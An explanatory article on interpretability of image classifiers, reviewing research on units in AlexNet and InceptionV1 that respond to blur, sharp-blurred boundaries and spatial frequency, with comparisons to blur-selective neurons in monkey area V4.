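# Image-network features that respond to resolution and image quality

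## What would it mean for a unit to detect resolution or image quality?

An image-recognition network is a program that identifies what a photograph shows, such as a kind of animal, through a long series of small calculations. Researchers who study the intermediate steps have found parts of these networks that respond to edges, curves, fur and eyes. Other parts respond to how sharp, coarse, noisy or compressed the picture is.

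In a photograph of a small bird on a branch, the bird may be in sharp focus while the garden behind it is blurred. The picture's label gives only the species, but the difference in sharpness shows where the bird is. *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) studies blur in the image classifier AlexNet. It points out that many categories in the standard photograph collections, including birds and insects, have pictures like this, which makes blur a key clue to the object's location. Training on such pictures can therefore reward a network for detecting sharpness, even though nobody set it that task.

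Whether a given part of the network really registers sharpness is harder to settle than it sounds.

### Units, layers and receptive fields

The smallest working part of a network is a neuron, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, write its calculation as

f(x) = φ(wᵀx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w a list of weights, b a constant and φ a simple non-linear function. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and passes the sum through φ. In the networks they examine, φ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. An input with a positive weight raises the response and an input with a negative weight suppresses it.

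Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects only to a small window of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights. Applying these weights across the input produces a map of responses called a channel. Here, a unit means one channel, or a single neuron in a layer without shared weights. Many networks also have pooling steps, which keep the largest response in each small neighbourhood and discard the rest.

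The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect its response at one position, so the unit can detect blur only from the pixels in that part. The field grows with depth. With 3-by-3 windows, it covers 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second. Pooling widens it faster.

Training sets the weights. Using a million or more pictures, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No engineer decides what a particular unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

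### What each degradation does to the frequencies in an image

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness alternates across an image, measured in cycles per pixel. Feather barbs that go from light to dark and back every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25, and soft shading that does so every 20 pixels has a frequency of 0.05. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates at every pixel, which is a frequency of 0.5. Any image is a sum of brightness waves at different frequencies and orientations, and the Fourier transform calculates their amplitudes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that photographs concentrate their energy at low frequencies.

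Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets the width. The effect on each frequency is a single multiplication. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), a mathematical paper, gives the standard derivation: averaging with a Gaussian multiplies the component at angular frequency ξ by exp(−σ²ξ²/2). Since ξ = 2πf when f counts cycles, the factor is

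exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps about 82% of the amplitude of the soft shading at 0.05 cycles per pixel, but only 0.7% of the amplitude of the feather barbs at 0.25 cycles per pixel. The bird's outline and broad colours remain visible, but the fine detail in its feathers is lost.

The formula describes a continuous image, so applying it to a pixel grid requires an approximation. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) compares several approximations, and the choice matters mostly for very narrow blurs, with σ below about 1 pixel. Treating lens blur as Gaussian is a larger approximation. An out-of-focus point of light spreads into something closer to an even disc, whose width varies across the photograph with each object's position relative to the plane of focus. Because that variation carries information about the layout of the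 scene, *Seeing Through the Blur* (2025) uses it as a geometric cue to look for faked images.

Resolution means the finest detail an image actually carries, and input size means the number of pixels the network receives. Everyday speech runs the two together. Suppose someone shrinks a photograph to half its width and height and then enlarges it to the original dimensions. The small version can hold nothing finer than 0.5 cycles per small pixel, which is 0.25 cycles per original pixel. Enlarging restores the pixel count and leaves the lost detail lost. (If the software does not smooth the picture before shrinking it, some of the fine detail returns in disguise: stripes at 0.4 cycles per pixel turn into false, broader stripes at 0.1. The name for this is aliasing.)

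Doubling the size of a sharp photograph makes feather barbs that alternated every 4 pixels alternate every 8, which lowers their frequency from 0.25 to 0.125 cycles per pixel. A unit tuned to 0.25 would stop responding to them, even though the picture still contains the same information.

Blur and loss of resolution both remove fine detail, and researchers sometimes use one to simulate the other. Dodge and Karam, for example, note that their Gaussian blur can simulate small or distant objects captured at low resolution. But Gaussian blur weakens detail more the finer it is, while an ideal reduction in size removes all detail finer than a set limit and keeps the rest.

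| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Amplitude left by blur, σ = 1 | Amplitude left by blur, σ = 2 | Ideal halving and enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% | kept |
| 0.1 | 82% | 45% | kept |
| 0.2 | 45% | 4% | kept |
| 0.25 | 29% | 0.7% | the limit |
| 0.4 | 4% | under 0.001% | lost |

A blur of σ = 2 pixels removes nearly all of an image's content at 0.2 cycles per pixel, while halving the resolution removes none of it. A unit sensitive to that band would therefore react strongly to the blur but might not react to the halving at all. Most direct evidence on single units concerns blur, so applying it to resolution requires an extra assumption.

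The usual model of image noise adds an independent random value to each colour component of each pixel. Dodge and Karam use it to represent noise from cheap camera sensors. According to Yin and colleagues, such noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. A photograph is much weaker at high frequencies than at low ones, so the noise obscures fine detail first and barely affects broad shapes.

JPEG compression removes fine detail and adds false edges. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, and rounds their amplitudes, most coarsely for the finest patterns. At low quality settings, many of the fine patterns round to zero, so the inside of each block becomes smoother. Neighbouring blocks also stop matching at their borders, which creates faint edges every 8 pixels. This pattern has frequency components at 0.125 cycles per pixel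 and its multiples.

Blur and noise both reduce image quality, but blur lowers the energy at high frequencies and noise raises it. A unit therefore could not track quality just by measuring fine detail, since a noisy, badly focused photograph may contain as much high-frequency energy as a good one. A unit that signals quality in general would have to distinguish these cases. Detecting blur alone is simpler, though still difficult.

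### A blank wall and an out-of-focus wall

A small, evenly grey patch from the middle of a photograph could show a smooth painted wall in perfect focus or a rough plaster wall far out of focus. The patch lacks fine detail either because the wall had none or because the lens removed it. In terms of the formula, the network receives the scene's amplitude at each frequency multiplied by the blur factor, and a small product isn't enough to determine which of the two was small.

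In a toy circuit, one unit applies the weights −1, 2, −1 to three neighbouring pixels, and a pooling step keeps the largest result in each stretch of four. The result is 0 for an evenly painted wall and 2 for plaster whose brightness rises and falls by 1 every 4 pixels. Blurring the plaster with σ = 2 reduces the result to about 0.014. A second unit has a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 on the first, and it outputs 0 for the sharp plaster and 0.99 for the blurred plaster. This second unit is blur-selective by the ordinary definition, because it responds more to a blurred stimulus than to the same stimulus when sharp, but it responds most strongly, with an output of 1, to the evenly painted wall.

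Engineers had trouble telling blurred patches from naturally smooth ones before anyone looked for such units. In *Deep Blur Mapping*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2016) were building software to mark the blurred parts of a photograph. Their example is a picture in which severe blur has erased the texture of sand, so that it looks like the naturally flat body of a car. Older methods measured local brightness differences, or how quickly energy falls off towards high frequencies, and Ma and colleagues show that neither measure distinguishes flat patches from blurred ones. They add that a tool that only has to find the sharp parts of a picture can group flat and blurred regions together, but a tool that has to find blur must separate them. Jin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Depth and DOF Cues Make A Better Defocus Blur Detector*, met the same difficulty in a picture of a paper bag and some fruit,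 where everything is smooth but only the front fruit is out of focus.

Telling a smooth surface from a blurred one requires information from outside the patch. A light switch would have a crisp outline on the painted wall but not on the out-of-focus one. Ma and colleagues argue for using recognition, since a system that can identify sand has grounds to expect grains. Jin and colleagues use distance. A lens renders objects sharply only within a certain range of distances, the depth of field, so an object's place inside or outside that range indicates whether its smoothness belongs to the object or comes from defocus. All of these cues require a wide view of the scene, so a unit with a receptive field of a few pixels can signal at most that fine detail is absent there. Entezari and Bair acknowledge that their blur test also picks out units selective for blank or nearly uniform patches.

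### Four claims and the tests for them

Researchers usually begin by looking for what activates a unit most. One way is to search a large collection of photographs for the images, or small crops, that produce the strongest responses. If the crops all show soft backgrounds, the unit may be detecting blur. But soft backgrounds are often green and usually appear beside an animal, so a handful of top crops may share several properties. They also leave out the thousands of pictures that produce a moderate response. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) addresses this omission by comparing the usual measures of selectivity with scatter plots of a unit's responses.

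The other way is feature visualization, which generates an image. It starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response, changes the pixels to increase that response, and repeats. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article on units that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail, argues that the result is causal evidence, because each pixel was changed from noise in a way that made the unit respond more. The result is harder to interpret for questions of sharpness, because many versions of the procedure penalise fine-grained patterns to keep the image legible, and a smooth area may come from the penalty rather than the unit.

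Both methods suggest what to test. "This unit detects blur" can mean any of four claims, and what counts as a successful test depends on which one is meant.

The weakest claim is that degradation changes the unit's response. Comparing the unit's activations for a photograph and a degraded copy can support this claim. Dodge and Karam make this comparison with the filter outputs for a photograph of a cat. However, nearly every unit will pass this test. A unit that responds to thin lines stops responding when blur erases them. It would also stop if someone painted over the lines, so the change doesn't show that the unit detects blur specifically.

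A stronger claim is that the unit prefers the degradation, meaning only that it responds more to degraded pictures than to clean ones. The suitable test is a tuning curve, which plots the response as the experimenter varies one property in steps, such as blur from σ = 0 upwards, while keeping the content fixed. For resolution, the experimenter would have to vary the finest detail and keep the input size constant. A peak in the curve does not always show a preference. If every test shape suppresses a unit, strong blur wipes out the shapes and lifts the suppression, so the response rises back to around zero, its highest value in the experiment. Entezari and Bair describe this pattern and for that reason accept only peaks at intermediate blur. A tuning curve can also miss a preference. If a unit responds to sharp detail on one side of its receptive field and smoothness on the other, blurring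 the whole stimulus strengthens the response to one side and weakens the response to the other, so the curve may show no preference for blur.

A layer may also carry information about image quality that no single unit carries. To test whether quality can be decoded from many units together, researchers freeze the network, record a layer's activations for pictures of known quality, and train a linear probe on them. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Its accuracy on new pictures measures how easily the information can be decoded. If thousands of units each shift very slightly under blur, the probe can combine those shifts to classify pictures almost perfectly, even if no unit is selective for blur. High accuracy may also reflect differences in subject matter rather than blur if the blurred training pictures happen to show different things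 from the sharp ones. Using the same photographs in both conditions avoids this problem. Even when a probe can extract information about blur, the network's later layers may not do so.

Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. In an ablation, the experimenter sets a unit's output to zero, or to its average value, and measures what the network then gets wrong. If removing a supposed blur unit impairs recognition of birds against soft backgrounds but doesn't affect other pictures, that is fairly good evidence of use. A general drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence, because the unit may have had other functions and because a forced zero can put the later layers into a state that no real photograph produces. No drop at all is also ambiguous, since other units may carry the same signal. Experimenters can also intervene on the picture, as Yin and colleagues do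 when they train and test networks on images stripped of their high or low frequencies. Their experiment bears on whether fine detail helps a network name the object, not on whether the network detects that fine detail is missing and treats the picture differently as a result.

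## Which units in an image classifier respond to blur?

Entezari and Bair took their test for blur from an experiment on monkeys. In *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* (2018), Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy recorded from single neurons in V4, an area roughly midway along the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Many V4 neurons respond to particular outlines, such as a bulge at the upper left of a shape. Earlier experiments had generally used shapes with crisp edges, so they did not show how these neurons respond to blurred edges.

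### Monkey neurons that prefer soft edges

Oleskiw and colleagues studied 65 neurons in two rhesus monkeys. They showed each neuron 366 sharp shapes, made by rotating 51 basic outlines in steps of 45 degrees, and picked five to eight that ranged from weakly to strongly effective at driving the neuron's response. They then showed these at up to nine levels of Gaussian blur, with a median of 20 repetitions. The standard deviation of the blur ran from 0.005 to 0.64 times the radius of the large circle in the set, and at the highest level every shape was a formless smudge.

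Responses fell with increasing blur in 42 neurons (65%), as expected, since most V4 neurons fire less as an edge loses contrast. In 11 neurons (17%), the response peaked at intermediate blur. Five neurons responded slightly more with some blur, then declined steeply as blur increased, and the other seven fired least at intermediate blur.

Blurring a shape also enlarges it slightly, dims it and rounds its corners, so a neuron that responds to one of those changes might only appear to prefer blur. Oleskiw and colleagues tested each possibility. Making the shapes 10% larger or smaller did not shift the preferred blur in any of the 26 neurons they checked. They also showed sharp shapes dimmed to the average brightness of the blurred ones, and in 31 of 34 neurons the tuning curve for dimming differed significantly from the curve for blur. To test the effect of rounding, they gave the rounder outlines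 of the blurred shapes to a model of each neuron's preference for curved outlines. For most neurons, the model's predictions were worse than those of a rule that ignored blur.

A preference for intermediate blur requires some form of suppression. Gaussian blur never increases the amplitude of any frequency in an image, so a neuron that only added up excitation from coarse detail could not respond more after blurring. Oleskiw and colleagues suggest that fine detail inhibits these neurons and blurring removes the inhibition.

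A toy unit shows how this produces a peak. It has a weight of 1 on an earlier unit that measures coarse contrast (0.05 cycles per pixel) and a weight of −2 on one that measures fine contrast (0.2 cycles per pixel). If a sharp picture has an amplitude of 1 at both frequencies, the response is −1. A blur of σ = 1 pixel raises the response to 0.04, and σ = 2 raises it to 0.74. More blur also weakens the coarse contrast, so the response drops to 0.45 at σ = 4 and 0.04 at σ = 8.

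### The same shapes in AlexNet

Entezari and Bair wanted to know what such neurons respond to in natural scenes. They considered this nearly impossible to determine in a monkey, because an experimenter can show only a limited number of pictures while recording from one neuron, whereas a network can process millions. They chose AlexNet, a network from 2012. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair had already found, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, that many of its units have a V4-like selectivity for curved outlines.

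AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8. FC8 has 1,000 output units, one for each category. Entezari and Bair tested every layer except Conv1, which they considered trivial. They mainly recorded each unit's weighted sum before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so suppression shows up as a negative response.

Their stimuli were 362 rotated versions of the same 51 outlines, drawn in grey on a darker background. Each appeared sharp and at six levels of Gaussian blur (σ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels), making 2,534 images. They used two stimulus sizes, at which a large circle was 31 or 155 pixels across, on an input of 227 by 227 pixels.

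For each unit they found b_max, the blur level of the image that produced the unit's largest response. A unit could count as blur-selective only if b_max was an intermediate level, between 0 and 32. It then had to pass one of two comparisons, in which mean(b) and max(b) are its average and largest responses to the 362 shapes at blur level b:

- lax criterion: mean(b_max) is greater than mean(0) and mean(32)
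- strict criterion: mean(b_max) is greater than max(0) and max(32)

Under the strict criterion, the average shape at the preferred blur has to produce a larger response than the best shape at either extreme.

The rule against b_max = 32 excludes units that every test shape suppresses, such as #164 in Conv2, which responds to a boundary between greenish and reddish regions that no grey shape contains. The rule works better for small shapes than for large ones, because a blur of σ = 32 leaves the centre of a 31-pixel circle with about 11% of its brightness but the centre of a 155-pixel circle with about 95%. With large shapes, the rule may therefore also reject units that prefer heavy blur.

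In Conv2, 62% of the 256 units gave their largest response to an unblurred shape, 28% to a shape with intermediate blur and 10% to one with maximum blur. Only 28 units (11%) passed the lax criterion, and seven of those passed the strict one. Far fewer units passed than responded most to a blurred shape, because b_max, the blur level of a unit's largest response, depends on a single image. A unit that responds most to one slightly blurred corner has an intermediate b_max even if blur weakens its response to the other 361 shapes.

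| Layer | Units tested | Size of shapes | Units passing the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 256 | 31 pixels | 7 (2.7%) |
| Conv3 | 384 | 31 pixels | 11% |
| Conv4 | 384 | 31 pixels | 9% |
| FC8 | 1,000 | 155 pixels | 36 (3.6%) |

The distribution of b_max was broadly similar in the other layers, but in Conv5 and FC7 the most common value was 32. Entezari and Bair attribute this to suppression, which they found was stronger in layers 3, 5 and 7 than in the even-numbered layers.

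They describe the share of blur-selective units in AlexNet, roughly 20%, as consistent with V4. The agreement is loose, because the share in Conv2 alone is 28%, 11% or 2.7% depending on the criterion. The 17% figure for V4 was also calculated differently, using neurons that experimenters had recorded because they responded briskly to shapes.

### Unit #118, from shapes to photographs

Unit #118 has the most prominent peak in Conv2. It responded negatively to every sharp shape. A blur of σ = 1 made some responses positive, and at intermediate levels all 362 shapes excited it. The largest response came at σ = 4, about a quarter of the radius of the 31-pixel circle and within the range that Oleskiw and colleagues counted as intermediate. At σ = 32 all responses were just above zero. The toy unit's curve has the same form, and Entezari and Bair conclude that suppression by fine detail in Conv1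 is common among Conv2 units.

To see whether the preference for blur they had found in simple drawings extended to photographs, Entezari and Bair ran AlexNet on 50,000 test images. A Conv2 channel has responses at 27 by 27 positions in each image, so this gave them about 36.5 million patches per unit, each at most 51 pixels wide. For each unit, they took the ten patches that excited it most and the ten that suppressed it most.

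They also traced each response back to the pixels using deconv-net visualization. This technique divides the unit's response to one patch among the unit's inputs in proportion to their weights, then repeats the division layer by layer down to the image. The resulting picture indicates which parts of the patch contributed to the response.

The patches that excited #118 were blurred across the whole receptive field, and the ones that suppressed it contained regular, fine texture. Two other Conv2 units with large peaks, #058 and #006, responded similarly. For each of the three units, all of the top ten patches were out-of-focus regions. These patches came from photographs in which something else was in sharp focus, except for one photograph that was blurred throughout.

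Two very different sets of stimuli gave the same result, which is good evidence that #118 prefers blur but weaker evidence that it responds only to blur. The top ten patches are a tiny fraction of 36.5 million, and Entezari and Bair don't report how strongly the unit responds to ordinary out-of-focus patches or how often a sharp patch excites it.

### Boundaries between sharp and blurred regions

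Five of the seven units that passed the strict criterion in Conv2 respond to blurred regions in this way. A sixth, #077, often responds most strongly to a gradual change in shading, such as the reflected light on the rounded body of a vacuum cleaner. Such a surface can be in perfect focus, because its shape and the lighting produce the soft gradient.

For the seventh unit, #041, Entezari and Bair defined a new class, blur-contrast boundary units. All of #041's preferred patches have a blurred or blank region at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the patches that suppress it have the opposite arrangement. Brightness may also affect its response, since the preferred patches tend to be lighter on the blurred side.

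Only four other boundary units are named as having passed the lax criterion, and the design of the test explains why there were so few. Suppose a unit's response is the fine contrast on its left side minus the fine contrast on its right, L − R. At any one frequency, blurring the whole image multiplies both sides by the same factor k, so the response becomes k(L − R), where k falls from 1 towards 0 as blur increases. The response therefore moves steadily towards zero, from above if the shape has more detail on the left and from below if it has more on the right. It never peaks at intermediate blur, however reliably the unit marks the boundary. Units that did pass, like #041, must get something from blur that this subtraction leaves out, perhaps excitation from soft shading on their blurred side.

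Entezari and Bair therefore looked at the preferred and suppressive patches of all 256 units in Conv2. They judged 36 of them (14%) to be primarily boundary units and another 16 (6%) to be secondarily boundary units. One that the shape test had missed, #115, responds most strongly to sharply focused objects at the lower left against a blurred background at the upper right. Another, #203, responds most strongly to small red objects against a featureless whitish field. In the shape test, any blur generally reduced both units' responses.

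A boundary unit could help a network find where a focused object ends and its background begins. Entezari and Bair compare these units to neurons in monkey cortex that respond to a boundary between two colours. Earlier work found neurons in cats that respond to boundaries between textures, even without a change in brightness. Entezari and Bair predict that monkeys also have neurons that respond to blur contrast, possibly in V4, and recommend looking for them with pictures in which only part is blurred. The high-low frequency detectors in another classifier are closely related to boundary units.

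### Fur, rounded objects and glare in the deeper layers

A larger share of units passed the strict criterion in Conv3 and Conv4 than in Conv2. Nearly all these units preferred photographs containing features related to blur, and many of the Conv3 units were boundary units. The preferences also became more specific with depth. Conv3 #052 responds to extended areas of fur, and Conv5 #026 responds to rounded forms. The table gives examples for which Entezari and Bair describe both extremes.

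| Unit | What excites it most | What suppresses it most |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2 #118 | Blurred regions | Regular, fine texture |
| Conv4 #177 | Blurred or featureless regions inside a boundary | High-contrast circular patterns in black and white |
| Conv5 #099 | Blurred background surrounded by sharp forms | Sharp objects surrounded by blur |
| Conv5 #039 | Flames and lights with glare | Fine black-and-white patterns, including writing |

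Conv5 #099 could combine several boundary units from earlier layers, each covering a different part of the border between the blurred centre and its sharp surroundings. Entezari and Bair consider its preferences consistent with this, but they did not trace its connections.

Three of the most prominent units in FC7 responded most strongly to photographs that were blurry or grainy throughout. One of them, #4064, responded most strongly to blurry pictures of coffee makers and other objects. These three units come closest to responding to the quality of a whole picture. However, graininess differs from blur, and the experiment included no noisy images to test whether a unit responds more strongly to noise.

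Of the 1,000 output units, 36 passed the strict criterion, and they represent categories clearly connected to softness. These include Shetland sheepdogs, Granny Smith apples, cans of hair spray, cigarette lighters and lit stages. Steam locomotives and computer keyboards also appear, probably because they often recede from sharp focus into blur in photographs. The axolotl, a salamander, tends to look blurry in any picture.

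An apple unit that responds more to a softened disc than to a crisp one prefers blur by the ordinary definition. But training adjusted the unit to signal apples, and a softened disc looks more like a shaded sphere than a flat one does, so the unit doesn't necessarily detect blur in any useful sense. Entezari and Bair suggest that blur selectivity may differ fundamentally between early and late layers. Sharp birds and insects on blurred backgrounds were prominent among the images that suppressed these 36 output units.

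### Doubts about the labels and the stimuli

The names for the kinds of unit come from people's judgments of extreme examples, and Entezari and Bair call their classification subjective. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) give further reason for caution about such labels. They examined units that an automated method had classified as object detectors, and found that many of the objects failed to activate their supposed detectors, while other things often did.

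Comparing a unit's preferred images with its suppressive ones can also create a false sense of understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a test in which people see both sets and then decide which of two new pictures activates the unit. In one example, the suppressive images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to choose correctly, but it is still hard to say what the unit does detect. The same could happen with #118. Fine texture clearly suppresses it, but what excites it could be blur, smoothness, the absence of edges or something else.

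Blank regions are the clearest case of this ambiguity. Conv3 #302 has one of the largest peaks in its layer, and its preferred photographs show blank areas. Entezari and Bair suggest adding an independent measurement, such as the ratio of coarse to fine detail in the preferred and suppressive patches. This would make the labels less subjective, but it would not distinguish a blank wall from a blurred one.

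Grey shapes are also a narrow test for a network trained on colour photographs. The strongest responses to shapes averaged more than 33% of the strongest responses to photographs in the half of Conv2 that mainly processes brightness, but less than 10% in FC7 and FC8. A tuning curve for an output unit therefore usually covers only the bottom of that unit's range, and the unit's preference might change for images that excite it fully. Many colour-sensitive units were only suppressed by the shapes, so the test may have missed blur-selective units among them.

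The AlexNet experiment also had no equivalent of the dimmed shapes that Oleskiw and colleagues used. Blurring a 31-pixel circle leaves its centre at about 85% of its original brightness at σ = 8 and about 38% at σ = 16. Some units that peak at those levels may therefore prefer low contrast rather than soft edges. This explanation is less likely for #118, because it peaks at σ = 4, before the centre dims noticeably.

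Entezari and Bair show that AlexNet contains units that prefer blurred stimuli, and they make a good case that it also contains boundary units. They did not ablate any units. They leave to future work whether AlexNet relies on either kind to locate or identify objects, and which circuits produce the selectivity.

### Newer networks and larger sets of pictures

These percentages come from one trained copy of AlexNet, an old network. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, give a reason to expect different percentages in other networks. They compared three versions of each of eight convolutional networks. The first version was trained only on clear photographs, the second on a mixture with a small share of blurred ones, and the third on photographs blurred with σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels in equal proportions.

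They then showed the networks striped patterns of different spatial frequencies and recorded which frequency excited each convolutional unit most. Units trained on clear photographs responded most strongly to the highest frequencies, and units trained on the strongest mixture of blur to the lowest. In most of the networks, training with blur also widened the range of frequencies each unit responded to.

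A unit that prefers coarse stripes may not prefer blur. If it responds only to coarse detail, it responds nearly equally to a sharp photograph and a mildly blurred copy, because mild blur leaves coarse detail almost intact. To be blur-selective, it must also be suppressed by fine detail, and the preferred frequencies that Jang and Tong report do not show whether a unit is. Their results do suggest that the share of blur-selective units depends on how much blur the training pictures contain. Applying the shape test to their three versions would check this directly.

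The number of pictures that can be tested on monkey neurons is now less limited. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used computer models of 205 V4 neurons, which predict each neuron's response to any image from the activations of a pretrained network. They screened 1.2 million photographs for each neuron and had a language model describe what the 15 most effective and the 15 least effective had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions. For 96.1% of the neurons, the best new picture had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Random photographs given the same adjustments of position, size and rotation passed that threshold for 8.8% of the neurons.

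Lad and colleagues summarise the V4 descriptions as combinations of form, colour and texture, without singling out blur. This is not strong evidence against blur-selective neurons in V4, because their method relies on written captions. They note that vision-language models tend to focus on object identity and have trouble finding low-level properties that many images share. Showing the blurred shapes from 2018 to the models of V4 neurons would be a more direct test. Any blur-selective neuron found this way would still need confirmation in an animal, because Lad and colleagues checked their descriptions only against the models' predictions.

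## How does a network detect the boundary between sharp and blurred regions?

Entezari and Bair did not establish which circuits produce AlexNet's blur-contrast boundary units. The circuit behind a closely related kind of unit in InceptionV1, another image classifier, is much better understood. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues, describes units that respond when fine detail lies on one side of the receptive field and coarse detail on the other, and traces these units back to the weights that produce them.

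InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and, like AlexNet, was trained on labelled photographs. Its first five layers are named conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. High-low frequency detectors make up 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a. Schubert and colleagues found them unexpectedly while cataloguing the early layers, whereas features such as curve detectors were already familiar from animal vision.

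### What the fifteen units respond to

The first evidence comes from feature visualization. The images that Schubert and colleagues generated for these units all show a dense pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. A single image could miss other patterns that excite the unit equally well, so for unit 136 they generated a batch of images at once and rewarded differences between them. Every image in the batch still showed the contrast between fine and coarse.

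Many versions of the procedure penalize fine-grained patterns, but this penalty alone probably does not explain the smooth side, because it would apply to both sides of the image and the dense pattern survived on one of them. The dense side is always green and magenta, so the units may be somewhat sensitive to colour.

The photographs that most strongly activate unit 136 often show a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The unit also responds to patterns that involve no blur, such as the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal case and its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the units detect a change in spatial frequency, which often, but not always, coincides with the edge of an object.

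Researchers measured this orientation preference directly using artificial images with a fine, high-frequency pattern on one half and a coarse, low-frequency pattern on the other. They rotated the images in steps and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the results did not depend on a particular ratio. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations, and the family's preferred orientations covered the full 360 degrees. A unit that responds strongly to one arrangement does not respond when a half turn swaps the fine and coarse sides.

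These stimuli avoid a weakness of the AlexNet experiment, whose shapes were equally blurred on both sides, but they vary frequency rather than blur. Each side of an artificial image contains a single frequency, whereas the sharp part of a photograph contains both coarse shading and fine detail. A closer test would blur one half of a photograph in steps and keep the other half sharp.

### Two groups of earlier units

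A detector could get its orientation in at least two ways. The units before it might already respond to borders between fine and coarse texture, and the detector would only need to combine several of them along its own border. Or the earlier units might respond to fine or coarse texture at any orientation, and the detector's weights would determine which texture it responds to on each side.

Schubert and colleagues found that most of the strong inputs to unit 110 from the layer conv2d2 excite it on the left side of its window and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. Lining up border units would instead have produced a stripe of positive weights down the middle. The inputs fall into two groups, one that seems to respond to fine textures and one that seems to respond to coarse ones. The other high-low frequency detectors draw on the same two groups in different spatial arrangements.

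Within each column of the window, the weights tend to follow the ratio 1:2:1. Schubert and colleagues note that this resembles the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in brightness. The Sobel filter subtracts the pixels on one side from those on the other, counting the middle row double. A high-low frequency detector does a similar subtraction on maps of texture.

One of the inputs, unit 181 in conv2d2, seems to be a border unit itself, since it responds to contrasts in texture. But its weights to unit 70 in mixed3a follow the pattern of the high-frequency group, not the central stripe expected if the detectors used it as a border unit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unit 181 may simply respond more strongly to fine patterns.

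### How the factorization works

Sorting weights by eye leaves room for wishful thinking, so Schubert and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. Let w(p, i) be the weight that a detector gives to earlier unit i at position p in its window. With two patterns, the approximation is

w(p, i) ≈ s_H(p) c_H(i) + s_L(p) c_L(i)

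The non-negative numbers c_H(i) and c_L(i) describe how strongly unit i belongs to each group. The numbers s_H(p) and s_L(p) describe how each group affects the detector at position p in the window. They can be positive or negative, since a group can excite or inhibit the detector at any position.

The following table shows invented weights from four earlier units to one detector, with only two positions.

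| Position | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Right | −4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The first group has memberships of 4 for A and 2 for B, and a spatial pattern of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The second group has memberships of 3 for C and 1 for D, with the opposite spatial pattern. Multiplying and adding these numbers reproduces the table exactly.

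Without the rule against negative memberships, a single group with memberships of 4, 2, −3 and −1 would have been enough, with +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The rule separates units that the detector treats in opposite ways. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because each group is a sum of things that are present.

Schubert and colleagues set the number of groups, so getting two is not a discovery in itself. Their evidence comes from applying feature visualization to each group's weighted combination of units, which they call the HF-factor and the LF-factor. The HF-factor produced a generic fine pattern, and the LF-factor produced a generic coarse one.

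Schubert and colleagues then tested both factors on artificial patterns, each with a single frequency, at wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The responses depended on frequency but depended little on orientation. Averaged over orientations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. The HF-factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain the colours in the generated images.

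The HF-factor and the LF-factor each draw on a group of conv2d2 units. The five largest weights from conv2d2 to the HF-factor are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and those to the LF-factor decline even more gradually, from 0.44 to 0.34. Someone studying these units one at a time could easily miss both signals.

### The linear approximation

A table of direct weights exists only between adjacent layers. In InceptionV1, an extra step between conv2d2 and mixed3a compresses the many channels into a small number. To get one table from conv2d2 to mixed3a, Schubert and colleagues leave out the non-linear function φ after the compression and multiply the weights on either side of it. They make the same simplification to trace the circuit one layer further back, to conv2d1.

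Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intermediate unit computes φ(3a − 2b) from two earlier responses, a and b, and that a detector gives this unit a weight of 4. Leaving out φ approximates the detector's input as 12a − 8b. When a and b are both 1, both the real network and the approximation give 4. When a is 0 and b is 1, the intermediate sum is negative, so φ turns it into 0 and the detector receives 0, while the approximation gives −8.

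The table therefore shows how an earlier unit would influence the detector if the units in between were active, but not how often they are active. Schubert and colleagues say this is not a great approximation of the model's behaviour, and use it as a rough guide to influence.

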